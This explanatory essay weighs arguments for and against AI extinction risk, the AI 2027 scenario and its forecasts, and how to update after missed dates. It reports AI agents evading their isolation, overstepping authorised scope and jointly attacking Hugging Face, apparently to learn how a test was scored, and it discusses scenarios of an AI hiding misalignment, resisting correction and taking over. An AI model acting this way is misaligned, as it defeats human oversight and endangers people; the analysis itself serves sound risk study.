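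Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would need. Language models understand instructions much better than those systems do. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give anyone tumours and explained why. His test shows that a model can know what people would want, but it is weaker evidence about how an AI agent will act during a long task when breaking a rule would earn it a better score.

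Evidence from 2026 shows that capable AI agents sometimes break limits that people set for them, and that they can do it together and in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a test of hacking ability exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that OpenAI dropped a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised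 scope. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Such behaviour is evidence against relying on a model's good answers about ethics. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently had a narrow goal, in a test that was itself about hacking, and their behaviour doesn't show that a more capable AI would try to take permanent control from humanity, or that it would succeed.

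### What "intelligence" means

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found plenty of criticism of the argument in the media but hardly any in scholarly journals. One exception they name is *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. It assumes general intelligence when it describes an AI that surpasses people in every respect and so escapes their control, but only instrumental intelligence, the narrow sense that Bostrom gave the word, when it describes an AI that could pursue any goal, however absurd. A generally intelligent AI should also be able to think about whether its goals are worth pursuing, and it might give up the absurd ones.

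The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar doubt in a newspaper interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She didn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong.

The objection is fair against writers who switch between the two senses of "intelligence", but a supporter can restate the argument without the word. Carlsmith's premises refer to specific abilities, and an AI that had them would be dangerous whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. Nor does the ability to think about goals guarantee a change of goals. Plenty of people can explain the moral case against eating meat, find no fault in it, and still eat it. An AI might likewise understand human values and not act on them. How often that would happen depends on how people train it, not on how we define intelligence.

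### Whether AI could keep improving itself

Thorstad disputes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in a separate paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that improvements tend to become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and that a process can't go much faster than its slowest part.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the pace of progress depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability also doubles the speed of AI research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If each requires three times as much, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Progress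 accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before. In the first case, physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people.

Nobody knows which side of the line AI research is on, or whether it will stay there. Bottlenecks make an explosion less likely, because faster thinking doesn't help much with an experiment that has to run for a month. *AI 2027* already allows for such bottlenecks, and Alexander, one of its authors, has further reasons to expect some slowing. In *My AI Opinions* he suggests that limits on training data make it easier for AI to improve up to the human level than beyond it. He also notes that AI can beat experts at a task by being massively better than they are in some respects while remaining very bad in others.

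Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If companies put millions of AI systems of roughly human intelligence in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, people could lose a conflict with them simply because there are so many. They also think that arguments about the limits of present methods apply more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years. If Thorstad is right, humanity may still face very powerful AI, but would probably have much more warning.

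### Chances to intervene

More time helps if people use it to stop what is going wrong. Swoboda and colleagues count the hope that people will do so among the most popular objections to worrying about existential risk, and call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that AI would have to pass through several stages before it could destroy humanity, and that people could step in at any of them.

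This argument is stronger for the early stages, when an AI is still fairly weak and its resistance to correction needn't matter much. A superintelligent AI could foresee people's attempts to correct it and prevent them, so having many checkpoints helps little if people act only at the last one. Checkpoints designed for a superintelligence that resists control would also miss a terrorist who used a much weaker AI to design a pathogen, which Swoboda and colleagues treat as a separate route to extinction.

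Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, is confident that people would act early enough to prevent extinction. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate hosted and published by Shapira, he said that bad things can happen without causing extinction, "and then we get an opportunity to stop things." Shapira objected that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman answered that if a company lost control of its AI, somebody elsewhere would notice, and the president could order a drone strike on it.

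According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that if companies rush to superintelligence, their methods of assessing risk will probably fail to detect a loss of control until it is too late. Even a company that did notice might find it hard to stop, because someone could steal the system, or the techniques for building it, while the company held it back.

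Both men can cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. The agents evaded their isolation, but people discovered the attack, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A short pause by one company is much less than the lasting ban that a cultural plateau requires.

Cappelen and colleagues examine what sort of accident might lead to such a ban. Small accidents are likely but don't frighten people enough, and one large enough to frighten everyone is less likely. AI would also have to be the obvious cause, with no easy engineering fix available. No accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years, though airships never recovered from the *Hindenburg* disaster. Cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year.

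They argue that safety work that prevents an accident can also remove the warning that would have prevented something worse. In one of their examples, an AI in 2030 is about to destroy a small city when a safety system stops it. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a stronger AI evades the same safety system and destroys humanity. They don't recommend allowing accidents, since preventing one certainly saves lives and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to make the most of the accidents and near misses that do occur.

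If there is no ban and alignment fails, people have to keep catching dangerous systems for as long as such systems exist. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year, if it never changed, would add up to about 63% over a thousand years. But the risk could fall, because AI could also help make AI safer. A risk that started at 1% a year and halved every decade would never add up to more than about 14%. Cappelen and colleagues expect less steady progress, with new abilities repeatedly getting ahead of safety methods and developers responding to safe systems by building more powerful ones. This makes perfect oversight for thousands of years look unlikely, but it is a weaker reason to expect catastrophe in any particular century.

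### Whether AI would win

Some critics of *AI 2027* object to its ending more than its dates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that disagreement aside. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can surely put sensors, lamps and filters into people's buildings.

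He starts with the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in the race ending. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. Constant genetic monitoring of the environment would make it hard to spread a new germ unnoticed. For software, he expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with excellent AI could find the bugs before release. People could also use their own AI to point out manipulation by an extremely persuasive AI.

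Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. But he thinks a defence that might work could be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose from a failed attack. He also says that his case gets stronger the longer AI takes to arrive, so his objection depends partly on the date.

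Multiplying the three factors assumes that the defences work independently, but the same AI might run or disable all of them. Buterin recognises this and names three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must be in charge of physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. The race ending violates the first condition, since the American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and merge. His objection is therefore strongest in a world with several capable AI systems, at least some of which act in people's interests.

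Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, doubts that such an attack is practical. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that stories of extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then describe the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He thinks superintelligence is possible, but he argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a simultaneous global attack without being caught. He rejects the comparison with chess because a chess player doesn't have to transport the pieces over long distances.

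AI also needs people to keep it running. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says that it depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, and suggests that a truly intelligent machine would see that destroying what it depends on would be self-defeating.

Alexander concedes part of this in *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*. An AI that released a deadly germ today would soon lose its power stations and data centres, so only an AI that didn't care about its own survival would do it. Self-replicating molecular machines could solve that problem, but he admits that they may be physically impossible. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits instead. It behaves well, companies release it, and it gradually takes over most jobs and advises the people who still work. Alexander also thinks that demands for an exact method miss the point, because guarding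 against one method wouldn't make people safe, just as a bulletproof vest wouldn't make you safe from the CIA.

Much of Kaveh's objection does not apply if the AI waits until it runs the economy. It can then move its materials openly, with people's approval and at their expense, and needs much less secret preparation. It would also operate many of the sensors and filters that Buterin relies on. But the build-up would still take time, so extinction by 2030 is harder to believe than extinction eventually. The AI would also have to behave well for years without being found out, and make sure no better-aligned model replaced it. Agent-4 manages this in *AI 2027* only because the company asks it to design its own successor.

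## What a missed date does to the general claim

The claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 is much narrower than the claim that it will do so eventually, so a person can give up the first and keep at least some confidence in the second. How much they should keep depends on what failed to happen and on how much of the danger they had expected by then. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate which kinds of missed prediction matter most.

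### Ruling out one story

Let S stand for the race ending of *AI 2027* and C for an existential catastrophe. Every future that contains S also contains C, because nearly everyone dies in the race ending. Let P(C) be the probability of catastrophe, and P(C | not S) the probability that remains once people learn that S won't happen. Then

P(C | not S) = (P(C) − P(S)) / (1 − P(S)).

The numerator removes the story from the catastrophes, and the denominator removes it from all the futures that are still possible. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of the race ending, roughly as written, at 1%. Ruling out the race ending leaves a 19.2% chance of catastrophe. For that figure to fall to 10%, the race ending would have needed a probability of about 11%, more than half of the whole risk. Lifland's estimate of 10% or 20% for the AI's specific goals covers only one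 detail of the plot, so 1% for the whole story is probably too high.

A missed date also rules out scenarios that end well. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and humanity flourishes. If that ending also had a 1% probability, and neither ending can now happen, the chance of catastrophe is 19.4%.

The arithmetic so far removes only the scenarios the team wrote. But if 2027 passes without superintelligence, every other scenario that has it arriving that year fails too, including those nobody wrote down, and this could lower the probability of the general claim much more.

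### A period that passes quietly

Suppose catastrophe has a probability *p* of ever happening, and a share *F* of that probability fell before a certain date. If the date passes safely, the remaining probability is

*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and 300 of them end in catastrophe, half of those before the date. If the date passes without a catastrophe, 150 futures are ruled out. Of the 850 that remain, 150 still end in catastrophe, so the risk has fallen from 30% to 17.6%. The same formula works for any event that people are waiting for. The table includes a second starting point.

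| Share of the probability that fell before the date | What remains of 30% | What remains of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.8% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 65.5% |

When a predicted date passes without catastrophe, a person's worry should fall more if they expected more of the danger by then. Someone who thought 2027 was merely possible can keep much the same view, while someone who expected nearly all the danger by that year should give up most of the worry.

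The *AI 2027* team belongs nearer the first group than the title suggests. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that his median for AGI had been 2028 and that Lifland's, as far as he remembered, had been 2030 or 2032. Those medians imply a less than 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The chance of catastrophe by then was smaller still, since the killing in the scenario's race ending doesn't start until 2030.

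The right-hand column shows that very confident people concede little. Someone who is completely certain concedes nothing, because if *p* is 100%, the formula gives 100% for any *F* below 100%. Sherlock Holmes was in this position when he deduced that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contained a pearl. As the busts broke one by one, each empty one made him more confident about the next, and he found the pearl in the last. He was right, but if he had been wrong, the empty busts could not have shown him. Anyone who remains just as confident in catastrophe after every quiet year should check whether their original reasons justified that much confidence.

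The Holmes example comes from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* by Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), who also asked 61 students about problems of this kind. In one, a tourist waits at a bus stop late in the evening. There is a 60% chance that the bus is still running, and if it is, it will come in one of the six five-minute intervals before midnight, each equally likely. The chance that it will come falls to 56% after five minutes without a bus, 43% after fifteen and 20% after twenty-five. None of the students gave a correct set of numbers for this problem or a similar one about searching a desk.

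Many of them made one of two mistakes. Some kept the chance at 60% however long the tourist had waited. Others subtracted ten percentage points for each interval, which gives 50%, 30% and 10%. People can make both mistakes about AI. A believer who says that a quiet 2027 changes nothing is making the first mistake. A sceptic who only subtracts the missed share is making the second, and would go from 30% to 15% in the example with 1,000 futures, when the right answer is 17.6%.

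While the chance of any bus falls from 60% to 20%, the chance of a bus in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 20%, because the remaining probability is spread over less time. Someone who thinks that dangerous AI will come by 2035 or never could therefore become less worried about AI overall and more worried about the coming year. That combination makes sense only if there is something like a deadline, as midnight is for the bus, after which the danger is over. Falk and colleagues show that without a deadline, when each attempt is like a fresh draw from the same bag, both chances fall.

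An online edition of their chapter quotes a 2012 calculation of the second kind, in which Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined a coin of unknown weighting being tossed each year to decide whether AI arrives. If the chance of "AI" were 10% a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%. If it were 1% a year, such a wait would be no surprise. A long wait is therefore good evidence that AI won't arrive next year, but it hardly helps anyone judge whether AI is 200 years away or two million. In the LessWrong post *hope function*, the person who transcribed the chapter suggests that this reasoning answers a common way of mocking old technological forecasts. It does so only in part, because each year without the predicted technology should still lower the forecaster's confidence a little.

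### When the technology is late

Most of the dates in *AI 2027* are for capabilities. In its race ending, all four milestones, from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, fall in 2027. The first way the forecast can fail is therefore for the technology to arrive late, and a delay is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than the quiet period in the example above.

Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence will eventually arrive, puts half of that probability on arrival by the date, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if superintelligence arrives. Their estimate of the risk starts at 28.5%. If the date passes without superintelligence, the chance that it ever arrives falls to 90.5%, as in the table, and the risk falls only to about 27.1%.

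The probability of catastrophe falls only slightly because a missed date rules out early successes as well as early catastrophes. Out of 2,000 hypothetical futures, superintelligence arrives before the date in 950, after it in 950, and never in 100. Catastrophe follows in 285 of the early cases and 285 of the late ones, or 28.5% of all futures. If the date passes without superintelligence, the 285 early catastrophes are ruled out, but so are 665 early successes. Of the remaining 1,050 futures, 285 end in catastrophe, or about 27%.

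Superintelligence that arrived on time and did no harm for many years would be much worse for the general argument than a missed date. A supporter could say at first that the AI was waiting, as Agent-5 does in the race ending of AI 2027, but that would become harder to believe as the AI passed up better and better opportunities.

The example depends on catastrophe being equally likely after an early arrival and a late one. Suppose the same person gave catastrophe a 40% chance after an early arrival and 20% after a late one. The risk would still start at 28.5%, but a missed date would reduce it to about 18%. Almost all of that reduction comes from the belief that later AI would be safer, which a missed date doesn't confirm.

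It may also be hard to tell whether the technology is late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, separates three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people put it to wide use; and it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. The gaps between these events can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, the gains took two to four decades to show across whole industries, though software spreads faster. The milestones in *AI 2027* are of the first kind and happen inside OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company. A reader could therefore decide too early that the forecast has failed, because the economy has not been transformed by the end of 2027, or that it has come true, because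 a company says so.

The exact year may not matter much to people who have to prepare. Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". Forecasts from all the main methods have moved much closer over several years, and Sarma and colleagues give that shift more weight than any single date.

### Why the forecast failed

A war, a shortage of chips or a long pause in training could delay superintelligence without revealing anything new about how AI works. The forecast in *AI 2027* could also fail because one of its assumptions about AI is wrong. Its most important assumption is that AI speeds up AI research, and Good's version of the general argument also depends on that assumption.

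The progress multiplier in *AI 2027*, which measures how much AI speeds up work on algorithms, distinguishes the two cases. If by 2028 AI does nearly all the coding and most of the research at the leading companies, but algorithms improve about as fast as they did in 2026, then the mechanism has failed along with the date. If AI still can't do that work by 2028, the mechanism remains untested.

AI research could become much more automated without speeding up much. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need to automate more and more of their research just to maintain the present pace. They also describe a view on which hardware, data and diminishing returns could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research. On that view, *AI 2027* could be right about the superhuman coder but badly wrong about the nine months that follow.

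If AI turned out not to speed up research dramatically, the effect on the general argument would depend on the version. It would seriously weaken Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith put less weight on AI improving itself, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require it. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to speed up research dramatically or not, and assumes superintelligence arrives either way. They put the chance of catastrophe at 45% with the speedup and 15% without it, which averages to 30%. Clear evidence that AI doesn't speed up research would lower their estimate to 15%, but a delay with an unrelated cause would leave it at 30%.

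When a date first passes, people may not know which kind of failure occurred. Suppose they had put the probability of rapid acceleration at 50%, and the forecast had a 50% chance of missing with rapid acceleration and a 90% chance without it. The miss lowers the probability of rapid acceleration to 36%. The chance of catastrophe, given arrival, then falls from 30% to about 26%. That estimate should fall further or recover as the cause of the miss becomes clear.

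A miss can also count against the people who made the forecast. Take a reader who has no view of her own about AI and relies on the team behind *AI 2027*. She thinks there is a 60% chance that their judgement is reliable. If it is, she accepts a 40% risk of catastrophe, and if it isn't, she falls back on 10%, so her overall estimate is 28%. A reliable team that gave 2027 a 40% chance would miss 60% of the time. An unreliable one, she thinks, would miss 95% of the time. After a miss,

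P(reliable | miss) = (0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 49%,

and her estimate of the risk falls from 28% to about 25%.

If the team had been 90% sure of 2027, a reliable team would have missed only 10% of the time, and the same miss would cut her trust to 14% and her estimate of the risk to 14%. Readers who think the team promised 2027 will therefore lower both several times too much after a miss. Kokotajlo complained on the AI Futures Project's blog that a critic had credited the team with more confidence than it had expressed. The critic replied that many others had done the same and that the number 2027 had become the team's "claim to fame".

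The reader in this example has no other reason to worry. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's premises, published four years before *AI 2027*, has less reason to change their mind after a missed date, because those premises don't rest on the later team's judgement. But the premises and the forecast aren't fully independent. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If a missed date exposed a mistake common to the whole group, such as reading too much into good test scores, it should lower confidence in the group's other conclusions too.

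### If the date proves right

If superintelligence does arrive in December 2027, the forecasters will deserve a lot of credit, but its arrival on schedule will be very little evidence that the AI is misaligned or will take over. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge only at the committee's vote, so someone who beforehand thought the race ending twice as likely as the slowdown ending should still think so on the day of the vote.

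If the AI arrived on time, the general argument would become more pressing for two reasons. Its arrival would be certain rather than probable, which raises the risk in the earlier example from 28.5% to 30%. Researchers would also have had little time to work on alignment, which matters a great deal if alignment gets easier with time.

A correct date would also increase trust in the forecasters, perhaps too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on short, precise questions but poorly calibrated on long, vague ones, and someone who is good at extrapolating AI progress may have no insight into what goals AI will have. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the example of Peter Schiff, a broker who warned of the American housing bubble from 2006. He was right about the crash, but he also told people to prepare for hyperinflation, which didn't come. Only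 evidence about the goals of actual systems can support the claim about misalignment in the way a correct date supports the claim about timing.

### What a detailed story can add

One use of a dated scenario is to answer people who say they can't imagine how AI could take control. A single workable path to catastrophe refutes the claim that there is none, but a reader who knows nothing about biological weapons or robot factories can't easily check whether the path is workable. A scenario that misses its date is still mostly good for this purpose, since a plot that could have started in 2027 can usually start in 2033.

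Writing a story also exposes inconsistencies. The AI Futures Project gives an example in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Its team was drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, when they noticed that a robust agreement needs ways to verify compliance and that much of this technology doesn't exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do now. If they had only made a general recommendation to "agree to a pause", the gap could have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

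Their method is to keep asking what happens next, and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. One reader objected that governments often act on impulse and against their interests. The reply was that the question is only a sanity check, and that a plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves that way. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to *AI 2027*, in which a committee decides humanity's future by 6 votes to 4.

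The method was meant for policy proposals, but it also works for arguments on both sides of the debate about risk. The claim that a superintelligence would probably get its way is hard to attack because it gives so few details. *AI 2027* described how this could happen, so Buterin could object that it left out defences against disease. Sceptics who say that people would simply switch off a dangerous AI can likewise write a scenario in which they do, including who notices, who has the authority to act, and what the company's rivals do in the meantime.

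The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing scenarios has drawbacks. A story has to follow one path, and it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability", so near-certainties and guesses appear in the same tone. Readers can't tell which details the conclusion depends on and may spend their time arguing about the others. Writers may become more confident just because they have been concrete, while still confused about the parts they didn't work through. An event also tends to seem more likely once someone has imagined it in detail. The project considers anchoring on one scenario the biggest danger. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also describes anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts all the later ones, as more likely when planners rely on a single scenario.

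One remedy is to write several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, has five, each combining six major uncertainties in a different way. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each. Having several scenarios helps officials test a policy under varied conditions, but it makes the scenarios much harder to prove wrong. Critics can check the predictions in *AI 2027* because it sets out a main sequence of events.

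A more basic complaint about detailed stories is that a series of plausible steps can make an implausible whole. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about their own story of Sable. The complaint is decisive against anyone who treats the plot as a forecast. It is a much weaker objection to the general claim, because a future that departs from the plot at the third step may still have the same outcome.

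How often it would do so depends on whether the steps have substitutes. Suppose that whenever one of the ten steps failed, there was a 50% chance that another event would have the same effect. Each step or its substitute would then have a 90% chance of happening, and the chance of reaching the ending would be about 35%. China's theft of Agent-2 has an obvious substitute, since any close rival would put OpenBrain under the same pressure, and the AI Futures Project's later scenario uses two competitors a month behind. Showing that the theft was unlikely would therefore correct only a detail. Agent-4's wrong goals are much harder to replace. If a critic showed that ordinary training reliably gives AI the right goals, that would remove the main reason to expect a takeover in any year.

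## Whether AI 2027's dates are too early

In 2025, the *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. Many other forecasters still expect comparable AI to arrive decades from now.

The AI Futures Project forecasts several different milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the project now calls "AGI", is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So someone can expect an Automated Coder in 2027 and AGI years later.

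### The forecast at publication

Lifland later recalled that when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, most of the team's modes, the years they thought most likely, were 2027 or 2028. Their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with him on the timeline forecast, had a median of 2028. Judged by these medians, the scenario's dates were already about one to three years too early when it was published.

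One of the timeline forecast's two methods extended a trend that METR had measured. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. The forecasters estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how many doublings remained before AI reached it.

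The other method began with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as working in a very large codebase or without quick feedback. In both methods, they also allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A main target was the assumption that the doublings might themselves speed up, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

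10*T*(1 − 0.9^*n*) months,

which never exceeds 10*T*. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, wherever it started. For example, going from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work, takes just over 16 doublings, or 41 months. Starting from tasks of one second would add nearly ten doublings but only about six months. If every doubling took five months, it would add four years.

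With the accelerating curve, the predicted date depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape and very little on how capable AI is now. titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and that the team gave too little reason for choosing it.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he still thought an accelerating curve was plausible. An AI that can complete a month-long project probably has most of the skills for a two-month one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. More than a year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They wrote that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and that it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. titotal was therefore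 right that the 2025 calculation was poor support for a date as early as 2027. The flaws in that calculation aren't evidence for a later date such as 2035, though, and titotal didn't propose an alternative date in the critique.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its timeline model with one whose forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later. The forecasters' own views moved less, because they had never simply adopted the old model's forecast. Lifland's median went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder, a very similar milestone. In January 2026 the project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

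In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They concluded that events had moved at about 65% of the story's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. At a steady 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in about May 2029. At 75%, the dates would be November 2027 and late 2028.

That average came mostly from benchmark scores, data-centre construction and similar measures, and the results varied widely. The revenue of the leading AI companies had reached about 80% of the predicted level and has since passed it. But uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, was only 17% of what the team had predicted. Because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research, the low uplift is stronger evidence against its dates than the 65% average.

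In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless moved the team's forecasts earlier. Newly tested models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he now required an Automated Coder to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks. That change rests more on his judgment of the time horizon needed than on a measured trend.

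By August the team had found two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. In the simplest version, the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

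But nobody has measured the starting figure well. METR's experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029 if the uplift in August 2026 were 1.2, and in about September 2027 if it were 4.

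| When the forecast was made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2030 or 2032 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The August medians combine all three methods with each forecaster's own judgement. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a median of January 2029. The ranges were wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. When a forecast has such a long tail, the most likely year can come well before the median.

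In August the team also compared *AI 2027* with events again and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Until then, the team itself thought the scenario's dates were somewhat early.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November the team changed its mind, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw internal surveys, data on training and computing power, and test results for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 people.

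METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Scores on that version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

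The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once and the underlying rate didn't change. This matters for forecasts because a one-off jump doesn't justify extrapolating at a new rate.

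METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but said that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and did not yet do much of it alone.

Other, much weaker evidence suggests a larger effect. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight, partly because working much faster on some tasks doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already said in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

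Even the index could exaggerate the acceleration, as Infobae reports, because it measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the rate METR used for comparison, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times, not 1.9. Progress can also accelerate without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

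Outsiders can't check most of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, such as limits on data, computing power or new ideas. Readers can see only METR's conclusion that it saw no evidence that any of these would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in the latest one.

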